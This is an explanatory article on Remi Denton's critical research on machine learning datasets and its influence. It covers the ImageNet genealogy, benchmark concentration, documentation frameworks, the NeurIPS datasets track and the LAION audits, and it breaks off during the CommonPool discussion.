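# Remi (Emily) Denton's critical studies of machine learning datasets: influence and criticisms

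## What did Denton and their collaborators study, and what did they find?

Remi Denton is a Google researcher who studies where machine learning datasets come from and why researchers trust and reuse them. Denton trained in generative image models, which learn from example pictures to produce new ones, and then turned to AI's social effects. Their earlier papers appear under the name Emily Denton. Denton did nearly all of the dataset work with collaborators, most often the sociologist Alex Hanna, a colleague on Google's Ethical AI team in 2020. This work is part of critical data studies, research on the values, labour and power involved in making and using data.

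A machine learning system learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A benchmark dataset is a shared collection of examples that researchers use to compare models and measure progress. They train models on one part and test them on another, and a test score is only as informative as the test examples. In *Lines of Sight*, an essay for the magazine *Logic*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) give the case of a program that detects cats. If the test pictures include no outdoor cats, the program can score very well and still miss a cat in a yard.

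ImageNet is the most important benchmark in this story. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began it at Princeton in 2007 and had a first version ready in 2009. The full dataset grew to fourteen million web images in about twenty thousand categories. Few people noticed it until Li's team built a yearly contest on it. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won that contest by an unexpectedly wide margin, and deep learning, the approach behind it, soon took over the field. When practitioners say "ImageNet", they usually mean the contest data, which has only a thousand categories, more than a hundred of them dog breeds, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out. According to Communications of the ACM, makers of datasets for music or software code now advertise theirs as "the ImageNet of" their subject.

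### The 2020 programme

By 2020 researchers had found many problems in well-known datasets, mostly through dataset audits, which are examinations of a dataset's contents or origins, usually by people who did not make it. Auditors tended to look at who appears in the data, and found that it skewed toward white, male and Western subjects. In a short workshop paper, *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed asking instead who built these datasets, for what purpose, and what the makers took for granted.

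Denton's group credited much of the paper's motivation to *Excavating AI* (2019), in which the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen examined several image collections to expose the assumptions in their categories. The group called its own version a genealogy, after Michel Foucault's method. A dataset genealogy traces how a dataset and the habits around it came to be taken for granted, without trying to reduce that history to a single origin story. Andrew Smart, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, was also the lead author of *Discipline and Label* (2024), a genealogy of data annotation that describes looking for economic pressures, professional accidents and the people behind them.

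The programme's central idea is that datasets are infrastructure. Other work depends on them, and people stop noticing them as long as they function. Somebody chose the categories, sources and labelling instructions, but once a dataset is in regular use, its users forget those choices and treat the data as neutral. Denton and colleagues saw signs of this in textbooks that barely discuss data and in papers that introduce new datasets without explaining how their creators chose the contents.

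They also described how this infrastructure shapes research and products. A training dataset determines which categories a model can learn. A benchmark has a wider influence, because a whole subfield comes to treat a better score on it as progress. Researchers use benchmarks much as biologists use fruit flies, which are cheap, available and simple, and they can lose sight of the messier problems that benchmarks represent. Because people move between universities and companies, they also bring their habits with research data into products.

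From there the paper set out four questions, each with a plan for answering it:

- How do dataset makers describe and justify their decisions? The group would read dataset papers and documentation closely, partly with a fixed coding scheme and partly by letting themes emerge.
- What are the histories of the major benchmarks? This called for deep study of a handful of datasets, including interviews with their creators and with others who had laboured on them.
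- How does a benchmark become authoritative, and what does that do to research? Here the plan was to analyse citation patterns, institutional networks and research practice.
- What do people actually do when they collect, sort and label data? The group planned an ethnography, meaning extended first-hand observation, in computer science hubs such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal. Much of what shapes a dataset leaves no written record, so reading alone would miss it.

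Denton and colleagues grant that balancing a dataset, for example by adding dark-skinned faces where there are too few, helps a system meet technical definitions of fairness, but they object to treating the problem as a shortage of data. Companies have gathered the missing faces in ways that wrong the people concerned. *Lines of Sight* cites IBM, which took photographs from Flickr without the subjects' consent in order to "diversify" a face dataset. Many of the groups in question already live under heavy surveillance, and collecting more data about them can deepen it, which the 2020 paper calls a "visibility trap". The essay also argues that if fairness means having enough data, only firms that already hold enormous amounts of it can be fair.

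These arguments concern how people collect data and what the data is for. They do not show that more balanced data leaves error rates unchanged, and the group did not claim this.

### The history of ImageNet

Denton, Hanna, Razvan Amironesei, Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole used ImageNet as their example in *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), a critical discourse analysis, which is a close reading of texts for the assumptions and power relations in their wording. They read the major texts about ImageNet's creation and impact, and concluded that ImageNet and other large vision datasets rest on three themes: accumulating ever more data, treating meaning as something a computer can construct, and hiding certain kinds of data labour. *Lines of Sight*, by the same five people, has concrete material on each theme.

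Li's project aimed for scale from the start. It set out to "map out the entire world of objects", a phrase that Hanna (2023) shows early in *Shifting the Frame*, a slide talk based partly on the history. The team entered noun after noun into several search engines and also took pictures from Flickr, and Li later described writing scripts to get around the sites' defences against bulk copying. This ambition is undisputed, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* also names scale as an important motive. The essay's further claim that AI's reliance on massive data is "contingent and accidental", one path among many, is open to dispute. AlexNet was a major success for the large-scale approach, and we can't test whether another path would have worked as well in the 2010s.

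The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet, a database begun in the 1980s that arranges English words in a tree. "Chair" falls under "seat", "seat" under "furniture", and so on up to "entity". ImageNet attached pictures to the nouns, which assumes that each noun has a characteristic appearance. That works tolerably for a red fox, but WordNet also contains insults for people, and ImageNet included those too. Crawford and Paglen built a website, ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could have a model trained on ImageNet data describe their photographs. The journalist Julia Carrie Wong uploaded a picture and got back an ethnic slur. Adding more photographs under that slur would not have fixed the problem, which is perhaps the clearest case for the group's view that collecting more data is the wrong remedy. ImageNet's pictures of a species also reflect what people do with it, a subtler problem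 that Hanna's slides illustrate with examples from the researcher Nicolas Malevé: the hammerhead shark appears as a scientific object, the trout as a dead trophy, and the lobster as food.

The hidden labour was done by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Search engines return many wrong pictures, so Li's team hired people around the world to check whether millions of candidate images showed the named thing. Li called the platform a "godsend". Researchers later scored their models against labels based on the judgements of pieceworkers they never met. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* calls this "ghost work", a term from the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri.

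The facts of ImageNet's construction are well established, and the textbook's account of WordNet, Mechanical Turk and scale is much the same. The themes are the group's interpretation of those facts, and another reader of the same texts might well have grouped them differently. A close study of one dataset also cannot establish how common its assumptions are, but Denton and Hanna's other studies are relevant to that question.

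### What other studies found, and what dataset papers leave out

*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), whose five authors include Denton and Hanna, surveys research on dataset problems, mainly in computer vision and language processing. It covers how people design datasets, how they inspect and repair them, and the wider culture of dataset use. Its measurements come from the studies it reviews, and some of them give the ImageNet history quantitative support.

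One team it cites, Recht and colleagues, tried to reconstruct ImageNet by following the original procedure, even using images from the same period. The new data differed statistically from the original. Most of the difference came from how the workers' answers were combined. Requiring more or less agreement before accepting a label produced very different datasets. Tsipras and colleagues found that ImageNet allows only one label per picture even when the picture shows several objects, and that workers tended to confirm whatever label the task suggested. So the claim that the "ground truth" contains somebody's choices has experimental support and does not depend on interpreting texts.

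The survey also reports that hundreds of researchers went on citing and using copies of several problematic face datasets for months after their makers withdrew them. It describes models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by reading hospital-specific marks on the image, so their high scores owed little to signs of disease. Researchers have devised ways to filter such cues out of the data, but Paullada and colleagues argue that a cleaner dataset helps only if the task made sense to begin with. They doubt that predicting students' IQ from short written answers, the task in one 2020 competition, made sense. They recommend carefully documenting why and how a dataset was made, what it contains, how it may be used and who maintains it.

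In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, working with Denton and Hanna, studied how dataset makers justify their work. They assembled a corpus of about 500 computer vision datasets and sampled 114 of the publications that introduced them, according to the study's public data, the *Computer Vision Values Dataset* (2021). They coded these papers for what the dataset makers reported about their procedures and the values the writing expressed.

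They found that dataset creators favoured four values, each at the expense of another. The creators put efficiency ahead of care for the people involved, and universality ahead of context, offering general-purpose collections where a dataset for a particular setting might have served better. They favoured impartiality over positionality, which means acknowledging that people choose and label images from a particular point of view. They also valued work on models above work on data.

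This kind of coding can show that a paper does not mention something. Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna go further by describing the missing values as "silenced". Conference papers have page limits, and researchers may have taken care over matters they never wrote up. Still, 114 publications are a much broader base than ImageNet alone, and what researchers think worth reporting is decent evidence of what their field rewards.

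### Counting which datasets researchers use

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), the most quantitative of the studies, examined how far research concentrates on a few benchmarks. It used data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers, datasets and results that Facebook researchers created and volunteers largely filled in. In June 2021 the catalogue held 4,384 datasets, with 60,647 associated papers. After data cleaning, the main analysis covered 26,691 papers in 133 tasks (research problems such as machine translation).

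To measure concentration they used the Gini coefficient, familiar from studies of income inequality. If a task has n datasets, dataset i has xᵢ uses, and the average is x̄, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

and multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects for small samples. A value of 0 means that researchers use all the datasets equally, and 1 that they use only a single one. Suppose a task has four datasets and forty uses between them. A split of 28, 4, 4 and 4 gives exactly 0.60, which was the median across tasks by 2020. Allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Language processing was a partial exception: concentration there grew more slowly, and under some versions of the statistical model its direction changed.

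The phrase "fewer and fewer datasets" in the study's abstract goes a little beyond what the coefficient can show. If four datasets have ten uses each and ten new datasets are added with one use each, the corrected coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.55, even though the original four are used as much as before. Something like this may have happened in practice, because Koch and colleagues also found that research communities kept making new datasets but used them at lower rates.

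Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the median task, borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of dataset use. The figure was 71.9% for computer vision and 27.4% for language processing. Image generation was an extreme case, where only 7.49% of papers evaluated on a dataset designed for that task. A borrowed dataset may suit its new purpose well, but the study does not establish how often it does.

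Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses. The count credits each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, so it only roughly shows who did the work. Four of the eight leading face recognition datasets were funded solely by corporations, the US military or the Chinese government.

Koch and colleagues suspect a rich-get-richer effect, in which elite institutions gain standing from their benchmarks and use it to influence what other researchers work on, but they say that evidence for this influence is outside the scope of their study. They also accept that some concentration is healthy, since a benchmark needs sustained attention before anyone can tell whether it measures what it should, and that only large institutions can afford certain kinds of data. Flaws in the catalogue affect their figures, including volunteers' sometimes subjective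 task labels and thinner coverage of older papers. According to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), the paper won a best paper award in the new datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### The interviews and the ethnography

Denton's group published the reading and counting parts of the programme, but apparently not the planned interviews with benchmark creators or the ethnography of computer science labs. *From Human to Data to Dataset* (2023), which Denton co-wrote with Scheuerman as lead author, examines how far one can trace the human subjects of computer vision datasets. But the group's account of what dataset makers intended rests mainly on what those makers wrote or said in public, and the group had warned in its research programme that such records are partial.

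Other researchers have since done some of this missing work. The Knowing Machines project interviewed 18 dataset creators about their practices and difficulties. Orr and Crawford analysed a corpus of interviews with dataset creators in *The social construction of datasets* (2024). Crawford had also written, with Paglen, the essay that prompted the work of Denton's group. Isak Engdahl spent time among computer vision scientists for a Lund University dissertation, *Pixels and Weights*, which follows how they adapt ready-made models to local use.

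## How did the work affect dataset documentation and the NeurIPS datasets track?

Researchers had proposed standard forms of dataset documentation before Denton's programme began. The best known is the datasheet, a set of questions that a dataset's makers answer when they release it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), who circulated the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* in March 2018, borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. By the January 2020 version, the questions covered topics from a dataset's purpose and contents to its maintenance, including who funded it, whether the people in it had consented, and how much any crowdworkers were paid.

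Two other formats, data statements for language data and the dataset nutrition label, also date from 2018. Denton's group did not originate the idea of documenting datasets, and did not claim to. If anything, the group was influenced by Kate Crawford, who wrote the datasheets paper with six others and whose essay with Trevor Paglen helped prompt the group's research. In three papers between 2020 and 2022, Denton and their collaborators added detail on matters that datasheets cover only briefly.

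### A document for each stage of a dataset's life

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, treated the making of a dataset as a form of engineering. Denton and Hanna were among the eight authors, all at Google. Software teams write different documents as a project moves along, and the group proposed the same for data:

- a requirements specification, on who needs the data, for what uses, and whether data is the right solution at all
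- a design document, on whether an existing dataset would do and, if not, how a new one will meet the requirements
- an implementation diary, on what the makers decided while collecting and labelling, and why
- a testing report, on whether the dataset meets its requirements and is safe to use
- a maintenance plan, on how its owners will find and fix errors and out-of-date material

Each document has a named owner. A datasheet can record many of the same facts, and Gebru and colleagues also advised makers to read all the questions before collecting anything. But a datasheet opens with the dataset's purpose, which implies that somebody has already decided to make one. In Hutchinson and colleagues' scheme, a team may discover while writing the first or second document that it should not build the dataset. They also argue that a team should not create a dataset if it can't afford to maintain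 it and can't accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained.

Testing takes two main forms. In requirements testing, a team checks the data against its own specification. In adversarial testing, someone plays the attacker and looks for harm that nobody foresaw, such as a privacy leak or a misleading correlation. The chest X-ray models that relied on hospital-specific marks had learned the kind of misleading correlation that an adversarial tester would look for.

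Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability in three phases: somebody provides information, a forum such as an audit team discusses it, and the forum then imposes consequences. The five documents serve the first phase, and the group did not claim that documentation by itself makes anyone accountable. They also wrote that the costs and benefits of such documentation needed more empirical study.

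### Who labelled the data, and on what terms

In *CrowdWorkSheets*, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) focus on annotators, the people who label examples, as Mechanical Turk workers did for ImageNet. Denton was the last of the seven authors. The paper criticizes dataset makers for treating annotators as interchangeable. It cites a study of Twitter images from gang-involved young people in Chicago, in which annotators with ties to the community gave significantly different labels from trained graduate students in social work. It also collects evidence on working conditions, including a study that put the median wage on Mechanical Turk at $3.76 an hour, or $2.83 after counting unpaid time such as searching for tasks.

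CrowdWorkSheets has 25 questions about the task, the annotators, the platform, the analysis of the labels, and the dataset's release. Díaz and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary dataset of 20,000 English-language tweets, which annotators rate for toxicity on a four-point scale. The table compares what a datasheet would reveal about this dataset with what CrowdWorkSheets adds.

| Subject | Datasheet | CrowdWorkSheets adds | Answer in the imaginary case |
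|---|---|---|---|
| Task | What the labels are; whether the content may offend | Which parts of the task are subjective; exact instructions; risks to annotators | Annotators see each tweet without its conversation, and get a warning about slurs and hate speech |
| Annotators | Who took part in collecting the data | Whose perspectives the makers sought or kept out | People with experience of online harassment; at least 10% of them over 65 |
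| Pay | How much crowdworkers earned | Which pay standard the makers considered, and why they chose the platform | $6.25 for a 15-minute batch of 40 tweets, or $25 an hour |
| Disagreement | Errors and noise; whether the makers kept the raw data | Who disagrees with whom; how individual answers become final labels | Low agreement; the makers release every answer |
| Withdrawal | Whether people who consented to the use of their data can change their minds | Whether annotators can withdraw their labels | No, because nobody can link a label to a person |

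The questions about disagreement make the most difference. The imaginary team measures it with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance. The team gets 0.25. If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, that corresponds to 55%. On a datasheet the makers might well report this as noise. In the imaginary case, though, annotators within many demographic groups agree closely with one another and differ from the majority. Suppose that seven of ten annotators find a tweet harmless, and the other three, who belong to the group it mocks, find it toxic. A majority vote labels the tweet harmless, and later users of the dataset never learn about the three.

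Because the case is invented, it can only illustrate what the questions would bring out, and can't show that the answers lead to better models. In one answer, the imaginary team rejects annotators who do not rate certain tweets as toxic, having chosen tweets that the researchers themselves considered unambiguous. This builds the researchers' own idea of toxicity into the data before anyone measures disagreement, although in answering the questions they at least write it down. The team also accepts that fair pay limits how many tweets it can label. At $6.25 a batch, rating each tweet once costs at least $3,125, and rating each ten times costs at least $31,250.

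Gebru and colleagues had expected different fields to need their own versions of the datasheet, since the most important facts about a dataset may be specific to its field. Srinivasan, Denton and colleagues provided one for art in *Artsheets for Art Datasets* (2021). Developers use machine learning to authenticate artworks and imitate artistic styles, and the group worried that such systems could misrepresent or appropriate a culture. They wanted makers of art datasets to consider the social factors behind a dataset's conception and design. The paper appeared in the first proceedings of the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, which opened that year.

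### Why NeurIPS opened a datasets track

The organisers gave mostly practical reasons for creating the track. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported that NeurIPS had been accepting fewer than five papers a year focused on new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. They attributed this partly to reviewing rules written for papers about algorithms. Reviewers at the main conference were not supposed to know who wrote a paper, which is hard to arrange when a dataset is publicly hosted. Dataset papers also needed extra checks, such as how the creators collected the data and whether it would stay available.

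Denton's work appears in two places in the announcement, and probably in a third. Vanschoren and Yeung cite the "(dis)contents" survey once, for the point that testing algorithms on toy problems or biased data can produce misleading results and public criticism. They cite a study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, not the survey, for their opening line that good models need good data.

At the end they thank five people, including Denton, for feedback on the post. This is direct evidence that Denton commented on the plan before publication, but it does not show what Denton said or whether anything changed as a result. Unlike Denton, three of the other four, Isabelle Guyon, Neil Lawrence and Olga Russakovsky, sat on the track's advisory committee, which NeurIPS (2021) listed in its call for papers.

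A third probable sign of the work's influence is in the documentation rules. Vanschoren and Yeung suggest four kinds of framework that authors could use: datasheets, dataset nutrition labels, data statements and "accountability frameworks". The last most likely refers to the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues, which proposes a framework, has "accountability" in its title and came out the year before, but the wording is the only evidence for this. Even if it is right, the group's framework was one of four that authors could choose freely among, and the other three were older and by other people.

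In 2020 Hutchinson and colleagues complained that papers solely about datasets rarely got through review at the top conferences, and they called for conferences and prizes devoted to dataset work. Within a year NeurIPS had a datasets track that gave a best paper award to Denton's own study of benchmark concentration. This is only weak evidence that the 2020 paper influenced the track, because several groups wanted much the same thing at the time and the organisers were concerned about figures of their own. Hutchinson and colleagues were themselves following Jo and Gebru, who had called for dataset development to become a distinct specialism.

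The track helped Denton's group by inviting audits of existing datasets, accounts of their problems and frameworks for responsible development, as well as new data. Critical studies no longer had to compete with new algorithms under standards designed for algorithms. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, counted 484 submissions and 174 acceptances in the first year, a rate of 36%. Critical work remained a minority interest, however, and about 15% of the accepted papers dealt with meta-analysis, ethics or explainability.

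### From free choice to compulsory fields

Submissions rose to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. The 2024 total was nearly four times the 484 of three years earlier, which is growth of about 55% a year. NeurIPS wrote in its review of the 2025 track that submissions had doubled every year through 2024, but that would have brought them to 3,872. Nothing connects this growth to Denton. A more likely cause is the boom in evaluating language models, which NeurIPS notes among the accepted papers in the same review.

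In the track's first year, the organisers required documentation but let authors choose its form. In 2025 they required new datasets to be hosted on a lasting public site and described in Croissant, a machine-readable format. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, licence, columns and data types, so that search engines can find the dataset and software can load it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate the basic file automatically. The organisers could reject a submission without review if its file was invalid.

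In 2026 the chairs also renamed the track Evaluations and Datasets. NeurIPS (2026) explained that disagreements between researchers often stem from how they designed their evaluations. Researchers who submit a new dataset must now explain what claims it can support and under what assumptions. This requirement is in line with Denton's earlier complaint that researchers take benchmarks for granted, but the chairs present it as a response to concerns about reproducibility and comparability.

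They also required authors to fill in Croissant's "responsible AI" (RAI) metadata fields, which record a dataset's limitations, possible biases and intended uses. Few had done so while the fields were optional. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, justified the rule as a way to reduce misuse and misleading conclusions.

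Gebru and colleagues did not want anyone to automate the original datasheet, because they hoped that answering the questions by hand would make dataset creators reflect and perhaps change course. The basic Croissant fields do not prompt this reflection, but the RAI fields partly do, since most of them call for written explanations that a hosting site cannot generate.

### Where the RAI fields came from

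The RAI fields contain the clearest borrowing from Denton's tools. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists CrowdWorkSheets among the eight existing toolkits on which its vocabulary is based. One field, for the analysis of annotations, concerns how makers turn raw annotations into "the labels that are ultimately packaged in a dataset", the same words Díaz and colleagues had used in CrowdWorkSheets two years earlier. The rest of the field's description, on treating disagreement as a signal and comparing demographic groups, also follows CrowdWorkSheets almost phrase by phrase.

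NeurIPS (2026) does not require that field, though. It requires eight others: limitations, biases, personal or sensitive information, use cases, social impact, the presence of synthetic data, source datasets, and the activities that produced the data. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024), the fields for limitations, biases and social impact drew on documentation from Hugging Face, whose dataset cards in turn follow the structure of datasheets. These three fields can therefore be traced back to Gebru and colleagues.

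The last compulsory item does cover annotation, including the instructions to annotators, quality checks and measures of agreement. Under the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, authors should also describe the crowdsourcing platform, how they screened annotators and what they paid them. Much of this resembles CrowdWorkSheets, but datasheets already included a question about crowdworkers' pay, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Artsheets and the paper by Hutchinson and colleagues are not among the eight toolkits.

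Denton had an indirect link to the track through Jessica Schrouff, one of the 2026 chairs, who had written a documentation framework for healthcare datasets with Denton's collaborators Andrew Smart and Razvan Amironesei. But Joaquin Vanschoren had the most visible role in these changes. Vanschoren co-founded the track, was still a chair in 2026, and co-wrote the papers that introduced Croissant and its RAI fields. Given Vanschoren's involvement, the datasheets of 2018 and the shortage of dataset papers, NeurIPS would very probably have created a datasets track and required documentation without Denton, though the optional field on annotators' disagreements would probably look different. Denton's comments on the 2021 plan may have mattered more than that, but the public record shows only that Denton was thanked for them.

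## What part did the work play in audits of LAION and similar datasets?

LAION is a German non-profit that publishes very large lists of links to web images, each with a caption. Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on these lists, and since 2021 several teams have audited them. Denton wrote none of the audits described here. The auditors cite Denton's papers, usually in a sentence or two of background, but took their methods from elsewhere. One team, which audited a similar dataset called CommonPool, gives Denton's work more credit. Denton also co-authored the paper on Imagen, an image generator that Google trained partly on LAION data.

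### From web pages to training data

ImageNet's makers paid workers to check each picture. LAION left the checking to software. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, describe how it made LAION-400M, which came out that September as an open alternative to a private dataset of OpenAI's:

1. LAION's team took web pages from 2014 to 2021 out of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
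2. They extracted links to the images on those pages, together with each image's alt-text, the description that screen-reader software reads to blind users. The alt-text served as the caption.
3. They ran images and captions through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture or a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. For an image vector u and a text vector v they calculated the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which should be higher the better the text fits the picture.
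4. They dropped every pair that scored below 0.3. That left 413,871,335 pairs.

The process is cheap enough that LAION estimated every $5,000 in donations would add at least a billion more pairs. But nobody looks at the pairs, and the filter repeats CLIP's mistakes. Birhane and colleagues tested CLIP on a photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, too low to pass LAION's filter, while one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The auditors made up both captions, so we can't tell how often such errors happen in practice.

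### The 2021 audit

LAION offered a search page for the dataset, and users soon complained that harmless words brought up pornography. Birhane and colleagues got the same result with words such as "Asian", "Indian" and "aunty", and some of the images showed rape. The search software might have been at fault, so they also searched the captions directly. The word "Desi", which refers to people of South Asian origin, matched 34,516 captions. For 11,782 of these (34.1%), the caption or the link contained a term from a short list that the auditors associated with pornography. LAION had labelled only 164 of those 11,782 as unsafe and 9,327 as unlikely to be unsafe.

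The 34.1% figure is rough. The auditors' list included "hot" and "adult", and they did not specify whether "photo" would count as containing "hot". They presented the count as a demonstration and wrote that real filtering needs much more sophisticated techniques. A high rate for a few words is also compatible with LAION's statement that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe. Still, the images found in the auditors' searches are good evidence that the dataset contained a lot of material its makers had not dealt with.

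The auditors cite three of Denton's papers (the ImageNet history, the "(dis)contents" survey and the study of dataset makers' values) in their introduction, where they summarize known problems with image datasets. Their search method does not come from any of the three. Birhane and Prabhu had published an audit of large image datasets in 2020, the year Denton's group set out its research programme, so their interest in the subject probably did not start with Denton.

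One part of the audit resembles a dataset genealogy. Birhane and colleagues ask how researchers came to build datasets this way, and they find a widespread belief that "scale beats noise", meaning that enough data makes up for bad captions. Denton's group had also identified the accumulation of ever more data as a theme in ImageNet's history. But the auditors cite a 2020 paper by Alex Hanna and T. M. Park for the case against thinking in terms of scale, so any documented influence from Denton's circle on this part of the audit comes through Hanna.

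Birhane and colleagues asked LAION for a more restrictive licence to limit the dataset's use outside research. They did not want LAION to withdraw it, and pointed to research showing that people kept copying and using three image datasets after their withdrawal, a problem that Denton's survey also covers. Withdrawal would also have made outside scrutiny harder, when companies were already keeping comparable datasets private.

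### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

LAION later published LAION-5B, with more than five billion image-text pairs. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-5B's English-language subset, LAION-2B-en, with LAION-400M to see whether the share of hateful captions had changed as the dataset grew.

LAION-400M comes in 32 files and LAION-2B-en in 128. The auditors took 100,000 captions from each file and ran them through pysentimiento, free software that gives a text three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They defined the Hate Content Rate (HCR) as the percentage of captions that score above a threshold P:

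HCR(P) = 100 × (captions scoring above P) / (captions sampled)

For the main comparison they set P at 0.5 and counted a caption if any of its three scores was higher.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Minimum image-text similarity | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292% to 0.304% | 0.341% to 0.347% |
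| Range across files | 0.26% to 0.33% | 0.297% to 0.382% |

The rate rises from 298 to 344 captions in every 100,000. That is an increase of 0.046 percentage points, or about 15% of the original rate. The auditors report a rise of about 12% because they allowed for chance. A sample may happen to contain too many or too few hateful captions, so they calculated an interval around each rate. With samples this large, the margin on either side is close to

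1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the rate as a fraction and n the number of captions. For LAION-400M that comes to 0.006 percentage points. The auditors then compared the top of the smaller dataset's interval with the bottom of the larger one's:

(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 0.122

They report 12.26%, and rounding presumably accounts for the small difference.

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the intervals do not account for software mistakes. Pysentimiento gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a caption that many readers would call partisan rather than hateful, a complaint that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. If LAION-2B-en contains more political news, that would also raise its rate. Birhane and colleagues asked other researchers to check the result with different software.

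The datasets also differed in more than size. LAION lowered the minimum similarity from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one, and the auditors accept that this could partly explain the result. They also suspect that LAION drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl. Their conclusion that "scale exacerbates hateful content" is therefore too strong for a comparison of two datasets with different filters. One way to test the effect of the lower threshold would be to drop every pair below 0.3 from the LAION-2B-en sample and count again.

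LAION's safety filter examines only the images. The audit found that about 0.24% of the LAION-2B-en pairs that pass it at the recommended setting have captions that score above 0.5 for hatefulness, a finding that does not depend on the comparison. Some of these captions describe sexual violence against women and accompany inoffensive pictures, and a developer who follows LAION's advice would still train on those pairs.

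Denton's work plays a small part in the 2023 audit. The auditors cite the ImageNet history and the survey as part of a growing body of research on auditing and documenting datasets. They also cite the study of benchmark concentration for the claim that "scale thinking" conflicts with social equity. The study supports that claim only loosely, since Koch and colleagues measured how few datasets researchers use and did not study the effects of dataset size. The auditors used their own method to measure hate. They cite a fourth paper of Denton's to criticize it.

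### The Imagen case

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), by Saharia, Chan and colleagues, introduced Imagen, which produces a picture from a written description. Denton was the sixth of the paper's 14 authors, all at Google. They trained Imagen on about 400 million image-caption pairs from LAION-400M and about 460 million from Google's internal datasets.

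Imagen's developers decided not to release its code or a public demo. They worried about harassment and misinformation, and their own small tests showed that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to show professions according to Western gender stereotypes. They also cited the 2021 audit, writing that its findings informed their view that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time" and demonstrated the value of rigorous audits and thorough documentation. Elsewhere in the same discussion, they cited Denton's survey on whether people know and consent when researchers use their data.

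Company researchers rarely state in print that an outside audit contributed to holding back a model. The audit was one reason among several, so Google might well have held Imagen back without it. But in this case the auditors influenced a paper that Denton co-wrote, rather than the reverse.

Birhane and colleagues objected to the citation. In an appendix to the 2023 audit, they accuse the makers of Imagen and two other image generators, Parti and DALL-E, of following a template. By their account, the makers write a short passage on the training data that gives little beyond its size, then discuss the data's problems in a section on social impact, "patronizingly citing" other people's audits. The makers then refer readers to an appendix that does not explain where the data came from or how it was assembled.

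The charge is fair for Google's internal data. Saharia and colleagues mention that they filtered part of the training data for pornography and toxic language, but they do not name the internal datasets or say which part they filtered. Outsiders therefore had no way to examine over half of the image-text pairs, and LAION took the criticism for the part that anyone could check. This is especially awkward for Denton, who two years earlier had helped propose a document for each stage of a dataset's life. Google may have kept such records internally, but the Imagen paper did not include them.

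In their defence, the authors named LAION-400M, described its faults plainly and kept the model from the public partly because of them. The paper does not list Denton as an equal or core contributor, or record who wrote which part, so we can't tell whether Denton argued for withholding the model or tried to get more disclosed about the data.

Google later made versions of Imagen public. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) include Imagen among image generators with millions of users and write that its makers disclose training on part of LAION-5B. But the 2022 Imagen paper names LAION-400M and describes a model that Google did not release, so it does not establish what data Google used for the public versions.

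### Illegal images and private documents

The 2021 auditors had warned that datasets scraped from the web would include illegal images of sexual abuse. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at more than a thousand images. LAION took the dataset down, and in August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a version without the links to the material that Thiel and others had detected. Removing the links does not change models already trained on the images. Neither Hong and colleagues nor Taylor and colleagues connect Thiel's investigation with Denton's work.

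Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs that another team released in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. It comes from the same web archive and overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. Its makers tried to protect privacy by running a face detector over the images, so that the standard download script blurs every face the detector found.

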